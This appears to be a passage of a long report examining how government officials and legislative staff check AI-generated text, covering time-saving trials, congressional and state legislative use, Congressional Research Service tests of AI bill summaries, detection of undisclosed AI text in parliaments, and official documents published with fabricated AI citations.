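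Outside critics have asked for more detail. EIN, an information service on immigration law, reported on a legal opinion that noted the lack of public information about how the Home Office measured accuracy. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, said the public doesn't know how the faulty summaries were spread across nationalities, languages, and simple and complex cases. If errors cluster in long interviews conducted through an interpreter, for instance, replacing a full check with a small random sample could easily miss them.

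The pilot closest to policy analysis took place at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which commissions quick evidence reviews from outside researchers. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of tool on 19 of these products between October 2024 and April 2025. Most were reviews with six days of research time. The ten researchers received extra time to reflect critically on the tools' output and were told not to use AI to write the text of the reviews. Their forms still record seven uses of the tools at the writing stage, though these may have been for help with structure or phrasing.

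After finishing each product, the researchers commented on how easily they could trace and confirm the tool's information. Avis and colleagues classed 33% of these comments as positive, 44% as mixed and 22% as negative. For the general chatbot, 38% of comments were negative, compared with 11% for the specialised research assistant. The tools made a "superficial" contribution to 11 of the 19 products.

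These are professional reviewers' opinions about whether output could be verified, and they are useful for choosing a tool. The form had no space to record how many references a researcher opened or how many turned out to be wrong. The pilot therefore produced no error count or checking rate, even though it had expert staff, extra time and a form for every product.

### Whether the time savings include checking

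The main argument for using these tools in government is that they save time. If staff save an hour on a draft and a colleague then spends an hour checking it, the department has saved no time. The trials differ in how much of this checking time their figures could include.

| Trial | Reported saving | Whether it includes checking |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | 1.3 hours per report or briefing | Only if diarists counted it as part of the task |
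| Department for Business and Trade, observed tasks | 29 minutes on summarising two reports | Yes, for any checking the participant did before finishing |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight kinds of task | Unclear; checking AI output was not one of the eight |
| Government Digital Service | 26 minutes a day | Left to each respondent, with no option for time lost |
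| Digital Transformation Agency | About an hour a day on summaries, first drafts and searches | Unclear; staff said checking and editing offset some savings |
| Home Office, interview summaries | 23 minutes a case | Caseworkers' time only, without the specialists' |
| Avis and colleagues | No figure; 44% of comments on speed were positive | Mostly not; the form defined speed as how fast the tool delivered results |
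| *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, second office | 17 days a case | Yes, for any review before the case left the office |

The cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved is biased upward because respondents couldn't report losing time. They chose from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. Someone who lost 20 minutes a day to checking could only choose the lowest band, so the average doesn't subtract time lost. In the Australian trial, up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to some activities. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions had to go back and check whether Copilot's results were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the work manually from the start.

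The Department for Business and Trade handled this better in its diaries, because it calculated savings from two estimates, the time a task took with Copilot and the time it would have taken without. It also counted the time as a loss when staff threw the output away or did a task only because they had Copilot. But the department did not specify in its published questions whether staff should include checking, and their answers could not cover the time a manager or lawyer later spent on the paper.

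Thorough checking could use up all the time AI saves. At ten minutes each, checking about eight references would take up the 1.3 hours saved on a report. Some of that checking isn't extra work created by AI, since an official who writes a report unaided also has to read the sources. Part of the time saved may come from skipping that reading, which makes the saving hard to interpret.

In a small observed test, people without Copilot took almost 42 minutes to compare two reports, and people with it took under 13. Much of the difference was presumably time spent reading the reports. The Copilot users' summaries were more accurate, so reading less did no visible harm in this test. But they would have been less able to notice if Copilot had left out something important.

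Specialists had to check every asylum summary, and they passed 91 out of every 100. Each summary that passed saved a caseworker 23 minutes, which comes to 2,093 minutes per 100 summaries checked. The saving therefore disappears if each check takes more than about 21 minutes. Caseworkers with a summary still spent around 49 minutes reviewing a transcript, which suggests that a careful accuracy check could take longer than 21 minutes. The Home Office did not publish how long the specialists took.

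A department that wants a figure it can defend should measure how long it takes to produce a verified document. It could have some staff draft with AI and others without, have the same reviewers check both sets against the sources to the same standard, and total the drafting and checking hours for each set. It would also learn how many errors the reviewers found in each.

### Newer tools and older habits

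Staff in these trials used the AI models of 2024 and early 2025, and today's tools are much better. Invented citations have become less common with tools that search for real papers. Avis and colleagues describe how Haman and Školník tested ChatGPT on a literature review in 2023 and found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. Two years later, Haman and Školník repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, found it very effective at identifying real papers, and reversed their advice against using ChatGPT. The trials' findings that 9% of asylum summaries were faulty and that 22% of staff noticed false information are therefore poor estimates of what officials would encounter now.

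Staff in the trials relied on their own knowledge of the material, took less care with text they weren't going to share, and worked under time pressure. None of this depends on which model they used, so their checking habits may persist even as error rates fall. More accurate tools could reduce checking, because someone who opens 50 sources and finds nothing wrong has less reason to open the next one. The remaining errors, such as unsupported citations, might also be harder to see.

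Only new data can show whether officials now check more or less than in 2024. If the Department for Business and Trade has kept its diaries, it could publish the answers to question 26 for each type of task, then ask staff who use the current tools the same question.

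## Legislative offices: how staff use AI and who checks

A legislative aide may send a text straight to the member or into the public record, without several people reading it first, as they would a ministry's briefing. Most of the evidence on whether these aides check AI output comes from journalists' interviews. One research service also tested AI summaries before letting anyone rely on them, and most of the summaries failed.

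### Surveys of use

The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff between 3 February and 20 April 2026, according to its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% of them said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten said they use AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research (42%) and writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40%). The sample covers Congress, the administration and federal agencies, so these figures don't describe congressional offices alone.

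The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 20% of legislative staff used AI in 2024 and 44% in 2025. McNally reports in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter for state legislatures, that the share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20% to 23.5%. Will Clark of the National Conference thinks actual use is higher, because the survey counts only people "willing to admit that they're using this".

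The slides that NCSL presented on its 2024 survey cover current use, planned use, awareness of colleagues' use and office policies, but not checking. An aide would count towards the 44% whether they opened every source or pasted in an answer unread. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous survey in March 2026 said they use AI in their work and that it makes them more efficient, but it gives no results on checking either.

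### Members' offices in Congress

In the summer of 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of its summary was garbled and included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", because one of her staff had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record. Luna wrote that "most staff use it". The Washington Post described the episode in an investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in August.

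Anyone who read the first line carefully would have noticed the stray words, so they are good evidence that nobody proofread the final version. They also make it unlikely that anybody verified the summary, though the rest of it may have been accurate. A colleague could have checked the phrase "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)" in the same line by comparing the two texts. Deleting the stray words would have made the summary look finished without making it more reliable, and nobody outside the office would then have known about the mistake.

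The Post's reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, and most of the staff said they didn't know the rules on AI. Nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone the House or Senate had formally disciplined for breaking the rules. In theory, the penalties range from losing access to AI tools to dismissal, fines and prison. The House's chief administrative officer would not comment on possible enforcement, so some cases may never have become public. But the chambers rely largely on staff to report their colleagues or themselves, which few people are likely to do.

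Better enforcement of the House rules would do little for accuracy, because the rules mostly restrict what staff may put into a chatbot and what they may use it for. Luna's aide did not break any of them.

That leaves each office to decide for itself. An office that wants one of the 6,000 Copilot licences the House bought in 2025 is supposed to have its own AI policy, but it is unclear how many have written one. The trainer Aubrey Wilson told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that some members have banned AI while others' staff have fully adopted it. She said the chambers' IT departments approve tools but provide little training, because they want members to set the limits. A former senior Republican aide told the Post that his office "just had a free-for-all".

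Whether an aide checks AI output seems to depend partly on the task. Sydney Broome, the only press secretary for a Louisiana congressman, asked Claude for the television stations, newspapers and reporters in a town she didn't know well, and then started calling them, which would have exposed a wrong number immediately. Another aide lets Claude run his office's communications budget and said he hardly has to touch the spreadsheet any more. An error in the budget total could go unnoticed until somebody recalculated it.

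Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has gone further than most. Her staff must take AI training and may use AI to streamline their work, but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches. Her office also conducts unannounced inspections. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't report what the inspector looks at or what the inspections have found. If the inspector looks only for machine-written prose, the inspections will enforce the ban on final products but miss a wrong AI-generated figure that an aide has put into a memo in their own words. Checking a few statements in each memo against their sources would catch some of these errors.

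### The research service that tested first

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm, writes the official summaries of bills and has a large backlog. In March 2024 its interim director told a House panel that it was developing five AI models to help, and that he hoped to use them "soon", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). The service still wasn't relying on them on 25 June 2026, when its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that it had tested six models on about 1,000 bills and that less than 3% of the results met its standards (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*, 2026). Legis1, a company that tracks Congress, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 would have passed.

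Donfried listed four standards: accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. For a bill summary, accuracy presumably means that each statement matches the bill. A coherent summary is one a reader can follow, a relevant one covers the provisions that matter, and an objective one neither promotes nor attacks the bill. A grader has to read the bill to judge accuracy or relevance.

The pass rate sounds as if the models got nearly everything wrong, but it could arise from drafts that were much better than that. Suppose a summary had to meet all four standards, and that its chance of meeting each one was the same and didn't depend on the others. If p is that chance, then

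p⁴ = 0.03, so p ≈ 0.42

A model could therefore meet each standard about 42% of the time and still produce an acceptable summary only 3% of the time. In practice, a muddled summary is probably also inaccurate, so the failures would overlap and the rate for each standard could be lower.

Neither FedScoop nor the hearing extracts that the Committee on House Administration published identify the six models or the people who graded the summaries. The tests ran over two years, so some of the models probably date from 2024, and the result is a poor guide to how current models would perform. It's also unclear how many first drafts by the service's own analysts would pass the same grading. If only half of experienced analysts' first drafts passed, 3% would still look bad, but less so than if all of them passed.

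Donfried was also asking for a recurring $1.6 million for five specialist staff and access to a better model. A low pass rate supports both that request and her argument that AI can't replace her analysts. This is no reason to think the figure is wrong, but since the bills are public, the service could publish the 3,000 summaries with their grades and let others regrade a sample.

FedScoop reported that members were "stunned". Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said policymakers "can't have a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, said he had asked an AI whether it should replace the service, and it had answered "probably not". But AGI (2026), an outside group, had written to the committee before the hearing, arguing that the service must become more agile and innovative as AI changes how Congress gathers information.

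The committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, opened the same hearing by praising an AI tool built by Representative Keith Self's office. It summarises new bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement, all for less than a dollar a run, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. Steil called this "early proof" that AI can help members with legislative analysis, but he gave no figure for the tool's accuracy.

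The committee heard both that AI summaries of bills almost always fail and that a member's office was already using them with good results. Both could be true if Self's staff used a newer model or accepted summaries that the service would reject. To find out, graders could mark 100 of the tool's summaries mixed with 100 by the service's analysts, without knowing which were which.

The service's caution limits how many bills it can summarize. About 12 analysts write its bill summaries, for roughly 17,000 bills in each two-year Congress, according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026). (An AI wrote that article from a recording of the hearing, and it carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.) At those figures, there are about 1,400 bills per analyst. The analysts give priority to bills that are about to reach the floor, and cover about 97% of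 them. An aide who wants to understand one of the thousands of other bills may have to read it or ask a chatbot. Legis1 warns that staff may turn to tools such as ChatGPT if the service can't use AI to work faster. The service's standards apply only to its own summaries and don't stop an office from using the kind of text that the service rejected.

Donfried advised members to "go to CRS first" because she is "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis". CRS has split the work of summarising bills into steps and hopes to use AI for some of them, starting with predicting which bills will reach the floor. A wrong prediction would delay a summary but wouldn't put a false statement in it. CRS already uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyse public comments on regulations, but Donfried's reported testimony includes no error rate for either use. It plans to spend 12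 months in fiscal year 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot.

### Undisclosed AI text in Britain and Sweden

British newspapers and magazines reported in September 2026 that members of Parliament were increasingly using AI without admitting it. The reports were based on *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, a study by Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026). The team took 1,400 British parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were in general use, had a model summarise each one, and had models write new versions from the summaries. They then trained a detector to distinguish the originals from the AI versions. It gives every word and pair of words a weight and classes a passage as AI-written if the weights add up to a high enough total. The team did the same with Swedish texts.

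Suvanto and colleagues ran the British detector on 4,209 texts published between January 2021 and April 2026, first on each whole text and then on each paragraph.

| Year | Whole text classed as AI-written | At least one paragraph classed as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% |
| 2026 (to 29 April) | 2.12% | 15.45% |

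The 2021 row shows the detector's false alarms, since ministers and their staff were almost certainly not using language models then. The detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of individual paragraphs known to be human-written, but Suvanto and colleagues then tightened the threshold for the main analysis.

Most of the texts flagged for 2022 must also be false alarms, because ChatGPT only came out on 30 November that year. Edinburgh Napier University's press release, *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), nevertheless lists 3.5% of that year's texts as having some AI content. It gives a total of 243 flagged texts. A set of 4,209 texts written by people would produce about 99 false alarms at the 2021 rate and about 148 at the 2022 rate. Perhaps half of the 243 are therefore mistakes, mostly from the earlier years.

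The share of flagged texts nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, and the share of whole texts classed as AI-written rose about ninefold. This recent increase is harder to dismiss because the same party governed in both years. A detector trained on older texts might mistake a new government's phrasing for a chatbot's, which could distort comparisons across Britain's change of government in July 2024.

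The British half of the study is better evidence about ministries than about legislators' offices. The study and the press release call the British texts "motions", but they are written statements from Hansard, the official record. Ministers use written statements to inform Parliament of government business, and civil servants usually draft them. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) nevertheless attributed the texts to MPs and pointed out that the government's AI guidance doesn't cover MPs. The guidance does cover the departments that ministers run, and under it they should be open about their use of AI.

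The Swedish texts were members' motions. The detector flagged at least one paragraph in 1.0% of them in the 2021–22 session and 9.4% in 2025–26.

Suvanto and colleagues also searched both sets for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found no text that disclosed the use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. Without a label, a minister or party leader can't count on recognising AI text, since earlier studies that Suvanto and colleagues cite found that readers identify it about as well as chance. The study can't show how often anybody verified the text, because whether a paragraph was flagged doesn't reveal whether a person checked it.

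### Legislators without staff

South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff of any US state, and its lawmakers have no full-time aides. Some lawmakers do their own research with AI and have devised ways to check the results (Hult, 2026, *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*).

Kent Roe, a Republican representative, runs all his draft bills through the chatbot Grok. He told Hult that he asks the same question ten times and trusts the result if nine of the ten answers are very similar. This can expose an answer that the model makes up differently each time. But it isn't verification, because it only compares the model's answers with each other, and an error that the model repeats consistently would pass.

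Asking the model again can produce another error, as John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, found. A chatbot cited a South Dakota law to him that doesn't exist. When he pointed this out, it apologised and told him the law came from North Dakota, where it didn't exist either. McCullough was unusually well placed to notice the first mistake because his council maintains the state's code of laws.

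Al Novstrup, another representative, told the House in February that he wasn't qualified to judge the off-label use of prescription drugs. He then read out parts of an AI summary on the subject to support a bill to widen access to ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine. He named the source and said people should always be sceptical of it. His colleagues knew to be careful, but they couldn't tell from the speech which statements were true.

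Amber Hulse, a state senator and lawyer, used AI in a way that makes checking easier. She had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat, and she used AI summaries to find the relevant passages in those states' laws. A colleague used her research to amend his bill. Statutes are public, so a reference to one is quick to verify, at least for someone trained to read them.

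Lawmakers told Hult they were largely confident that the legislative process would remove errors. The council's legal experts review every bill before it reaches the session's list, and the bill must then pass several votes. These steps safeguard the wording of laws, but they don't cover floor speeches or claims made in committee, which can decide a vote without anyone having checked them. Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator, said that standards of rigour had fallen over the past year and that colleagues were no longer ashamed to say "I just looked this up". The council has no formal policy on AI.

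Idaho's Legislative Services Office, a professional staff agency, gave its employees much stricter instructions in April 2026. Its guide uses a real task as its example, a one-page summary of a state treatment centre's funding for the legislature's budget committee. Staff use ChatGPT to find the relevant part of the appropriation bill, compare it with the budget book and draft the summary. The fifth step is "where we leave ChatGPT and do the remaining work by hand." According to McNally, staff must check every figure and statement before the summary goes into the office's work. Few rules elsewhere state so clearly how much to check. The guide doesn't show whether staff follow it, but the office could test this by tracing the figures in a few finished summaries.

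### Why a research service checks more

Researchers don't seem to have much time either, so time may not explain the difference. Citizen Portal reports that the Congressional Research Service answers about 75,000 individual requests a year. Legis1 reports that the service has about 400 analysts and attorneys, so each would handle almost four requests a week on top of their published reports.

When a deadline is tight, though, the service shortens its answer but still checks it. Donfried told the committee that when an office wants a fully cited memo at very short notice, an analyst may phone to ask what the member most urgently needs to know, and send only that. An aide with an hour to spare could likewise provide three facts with their sources, but the member may well prefer the two polished pages a chatbot can produce in a minute.

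Staffing probably matters more. The service can give a tax question to someone who works on tax and ask a colleague to review the answer. A congressional office may have only one person for a whole area of work, so whoever drafts the analysis is also the only person likely to check it. In South Dakota, the legislator does both the drafting and the checking.

Anonymity weakens checking in both settings. Aides write in the member's name, so outsiders rarely learn who made a mistake. Luna said of the staffer who pasted in Claude's answer, "I'm not gonna knock him for that." The research service promises members that nobody will ever know what they asked, so often only the office that receives a private memo could find an error in it.

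That office does know who wrote the memo. The service has the most to lose here because it works for both parties and can offer them little except answers they can trust. One bad memo could make an office doubt the next. A member of Congress can often shrug off a sloppy summary, as Luna did. Slotkin chose not to, explaining that she didn't want "absolute schlock" in her memos. Her inspections require only a member who asks where a statement came from and someone with time to check, so they can be done without 400 analysts or a change in Senate rules.

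## Government documents published with invented sources

Anyone can look up the references in a published report, whereas a private memo may have only one reader. Since 2025, journalists, academics and lawyers have checked the references in official documents from Africa, Australia, Europe and North America and found citations of work that does not exist. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) had listed five such cases by June 2026.

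These cases help explain how checking fails because, once the press reported on them, officials sometimes had to say who had reviewed the text. South Africa's government gave the fullest account.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

Officials at the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies drafted the policy, building on a framework from August 2024. According to TechCentral, the 86-page draft had 67 references and proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission and an AI Ethics Board. The Cabinet approved it for public comment on 25 March 2026. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) links that approval with a special sitting on 1 April. The government published the draft on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to respond.

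On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that at least six of the references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. TechCentral reported that editors at three journals, including the South African Journal of Philosophy, confirmed to News24 that they had never published the articles credited to them. The count of six covers only references that don't exist, and some of the other 61 may be real publications that don't support the text.

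Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he said "the most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without proper verification. He promised consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance".

A month later a parliamentary committee asked Malatsi how the references had got through. He replied that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reported, and said there had been no red flags at any stage. Drafters sometimes warn that references are still unverified, but these drafters had not. The minister's office seems to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that somebody had checked them.

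By September he was blunter, and *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) took its headline from his words. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quoted him that same week as saying that his side had been "very, very robust in the feedback to the department" from the first draft. Both statements can be true, because a minister's advisers can argue for weeks about whether the country needs an AI Ethics Board without checking the references.

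The department has given two explanations for the false references. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that two officials had since acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy, which they had not disclosed. She also said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references in the policy had come from that document, she would not confirm it, because the investigation was still open.

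The two explanations could both be true. The Chilean document may already have contained the false references, a translation tool may have garbled real ones, or ChatGPT may have added false ones during editing. The reference to the South African Journal of Philosophy probably didn't come from the Chilean document, which would have had little reason to cite that journal. An investigator could find out where the false references came from by comparing the Spanish original, the translation and the successive drafts.

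Looking up each reference would have caught the fictitious ones, wherever they came from. At three minutes each, one person could have checked all 67 in under three and a half hours. Malatsi told the committee that the department could not pick up the fictitious references because it lacked "AI authentication and verification systems", but this check requires a library catalogue, not software that recognises AI text. The department confirmed the problem by the day after News24 published its report, so it evidently had the means to check the references but had not made sure that anyone did.

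The department suspended two officials as a precaution, and Jordan-Dyani said this was not a finding of guilt. In late May she expected disciplinary hearings to start within weeks. The investigation was still under way on 15 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Members of Parliament worried that the two would become scapegoats for a document that had passed through several levels of approval. Malatsi conceded there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

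The minister disowned the draft after 16 days, but the formal withdrawal took longer. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported the Cabinet's agreement on 5 June, and the official notice appeared on 12 June, two days after the comment period was due to end. The draft therefore stayed formally open for public comment throughout that period.

Seven unpaid outside experts, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman, are now advising on a new version. The department's staff are drafting it, and the experts' tasks include assessing its evidence and references. In May the department planned to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027, but by September Malatsi was promising only to get it to the Cabinet by the end of March. The public will probably wait at least eleven months between the first draft and the second. Critics had also attacked the policy's substance,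 which the panel is reviewing too, so the references aren't the only reason for the wait.

The department also plans rules on disclosing AI use and validating sources. Disclosure would have given the minister's office reason to be suspicious, but somebody would still have had to look up the references. Jordan-Dyani appears to recognise this, since she told the committee the department wants to move beyond relying on staff to declare what they used.

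### South Africa's immigration white paper

News24 soon found a worse reference list in the Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection, which the Department of Home Affairs had written and the Cabinet had recently approved. Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026) reports that News24 found hallucinations in 102 of the paper's 148 references, and dates the first official's suspension to 30 April, four days after Malatsi's withdrawal.

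News24 alerted the Department of Home Affairs to apparent AI hallucinations in a policy paper, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department announced that it was suspending a chief director and a director "following the detection" of the apparent hallucinations, which could be read to mean that its own staff had detected them.

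The body of the white paper doesn't cite any of the listed references, so the department inferred that somebody had generated the list and attached it afterwards. It withdrew the list and kept the white paper. If the department is right, even a careful review of an earlier draft would have missed the problem, because the list wasn't there yet. An office that checks references should therefore check the version it is about to publish, and check again if anyone adds to it.

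Home Affairs also hired two law firms, one to run the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. The review goes further than the response in any other case here, because it could uncover false references that no journalist has noticed. If the department published how many documents were reviewed and how many had invented sources, other governments would have a rare full count to learn from.

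### Deloitte's reports for Australia and a Canadian province

Officials can check text written by consultants when they accept the work. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. In August, the Australian Financial Review reported the errors, which included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

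In October the department published a corrected version. Unlike the original, it disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o through the department's cloud account. The number of references fell from 141 to 127, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Half a year later the South African politician Phumzile van Damme cited the refund as a warning when she called for the AI policy to be withdrawn, according to TechCentral.

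Rudge knew the field well enough to suspect an error from one title. The department's staff may not have known it as well, but they could have searched for the book or checked the published judgment for the quotation.

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid almost C$1.6 million for it and released it in May 2025. That November The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations, including some to papers that the named researchers said they had not written. Deloitte replied that it had not used AI to write the report, only to support "a small number of research citations".

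The errors in the Canadian plan stayed public for about six months. Someone reading about nursing recruitment could easily overlook four bad references in 526 pages, and a reader who trusted the plan had no reason to look up any particular one. The province had more reason than most readers to check the references because it had just paid C$1.6 million for the plan.

### The EU cybersecurity agency and the American children's health report

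Some faulty references are much less serious than an invented study. Researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany tried the links in reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were faulty. The magazine Der Spiegel published their findings in early 2026, and the agency acknowledged using AI for minor editing.

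About 5% of the footnotes were faulty, so a reader who clicked on a few might well have seen nothing wrong. A dead link also doesn't prove the source never existed, since websites move pages and a language model can damage a correct address when tidying up a footnote. Whatever the cause, a reader who can't open the source can't verify the claim. Software can test 492 links in minutes, but a person must still confirm that each working link leads to the right page.

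In May 2025, a US government commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released a report on children's health. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of its more than 500 sources appeared not to exist. One researcher said she had not written a paper that the report attributed to her. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that the commission's report also misdescribed real studies.

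The White House blamed formatting and replaced the report with a corrected version. A formatting error is unlikely to explain a citation to a paper that its listed author never wrote. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses contained a tag that ChatGPT leaves in text copied from it. This is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT for the references, but it doesn't show how much of the report a model wrote or who reviewed it.

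### The American grant notices

A year later Kennedy's department, the US Department of Health and Human Services, faced a similar problem in court. In June 2026 it issued new funding notices for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required grantees to teach "body literacy", which the department described as an understanding of how a healthy body works, and gave seven footnotes in support of the idea.

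Two counties and two organisations that work on sex education and reproductive health sued on 14 July. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up each footnote and reported the results in a sworn declaration, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). Two of the articles appeared to be "completely made up". Another three listed real authors, but the journals cited had never published the articles. Talmor's side then looked for similar articles by the same authors in other journals, in case the department had just got the details wrong. One article they found was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions. The plaintiffs did not challenge the last two footnotes.

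Judge Christopher Cooper, ruling on 19 August, wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" (p. 46 of his opinion). He did not find in that passage that anyone at the department had used a language model, and he did not identify a tool or a person. Some headlines went further, including Techdirt's, which said the court had told the department "to stop using AI to cite fake studies". *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) does not mention AI. It bars the department from implementing its 2026 policy for the programme, to the extent set out in the opinion, until the court makes a final ruling.

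The court didn't need to settle the question. It was deciding whether the department had a reasonable and explained basis for its new conditions, and a nonexistent study can't provide one, regardless of who or what invented it. Cooper called the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" for other reasons too, including its conflict with evidence on what prevents pregnancy. He did not reinstate about $67 million in grants that the department had already terminated, Common Dreams reported.

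This is the only case here in which an opponent tested the references under oath. To argue that the department lacked evidence, Talmor had to show that the closest real articles didn't support it either, which a journalist looking for an invented title doesn't have to do.

### The defence that the substance was unaffected

Institutions often respond that the false references don't affect the findings. Australia's employment department said the substance of Deloitte's review stood and the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte also stood by its Canadian recommendations. The US health department said the substance of the children's health report remained the same, and Home Affairs said the hallucinations did not "materially" affect its white paper. Malatsi was the exception, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the credibility of the whole draft.

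A reader can test the defence by crossing out every statement that depends on a false reference and seeing what is left. In the made-up Northmere paragraph about free bus passes, removing Harker and Lyle would leave no evidence that the passes reduce absence, but it wouldn't affect the estimate of what the passes would cost. A false reference can therefore undermine some of a document's findings and not others, and readers can't tell which from a general assurance about "the substance".

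Home Affairs has a reasonable case. A white paper mostly sets out what a government intends to do, and ministers can choose an immigration policy without citing a study. Cooper similarly called the American health department "perfectly entitled to formulate its own views". The body of the white paper never cited the false references, so no sentence lost its stated support when the department withdrew them. But this also means the list of 148 references gave readers a misleading idea of how much research lay behind the text.

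The Australian case is harder to judge. Deloitte was reviewing a particular system, and findings from examining it wouldn't depend on a law professor's book. But Rudge noticed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. Such a claim can still be true, but someone who looks for support after writing a claim will tend to find studies that agree with it, so references added later are weaker evidence than they seem.

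The defence is weakest for the grant notices. By law, three-quarters of the programme's money must go to replicating approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The department required body literacy even for those grants, although it conceded in its own notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching it nationwide. It needed evidence that the approach worked, and most of the evidence it offered was wrong, so correcting the footnotes would mean changing the argument.

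False references are also a reason to doubt that anyone checked the claims that cite no source. If nobody checked whether a cited book exists, it is less likely that anyone recalculated the figures or asked what the analysis had left out. Those parts may be correct, but the institution can no longer cite its review as evidence that they are.

The people who say the substance is sound are usually those who wrote the document or paid for it. They could support the claim by publishing a list of the false references, with the sentence each was cited for, the replacement source and the relevant passage in it. Where they found no replacement, they could remove the sentence and say whether any recommendation depended on it.

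### Who found the errors

In all seven cases, the people credited with finding the errors worked outside the institution: journalists, academics, a lawyer for the other side and the organisation that wrote to Malatsi. They had no privileged access and mostly used simple methods, such as clicking links and asking editors or supposed authors whether a paper existed. That makes it harder to argue that the errors were too subtle for an internal reviewer to catch.

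Internal reviewers may still catch some invented sources. When an official deletes one from a draft, there is usually no record of it, so collections of public failures leave out successful checks. The published cases show that several layers of approval can all miss the same false reference, but not how often this happens.

Outsiders also see only some of the documents. The errors came to light because the texts were public and had reference lists or footnotes, which somebody took the trouble to check. Confidential briefings have no outside readers, and many cite few sources or none.

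Public documents can escape scrutiny too. Invented references in a national AI policy make a compelling news story, and News24 found them in about two weeks, but a small Canadian province's staffing plan went unchallenged for half a year. A technical report on fisheries might never attract a suspicious reader. Real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for are also less likely to become news than invented ones, because a critic has to read and understand the source, and the author can then dispute the critic's interpretation.

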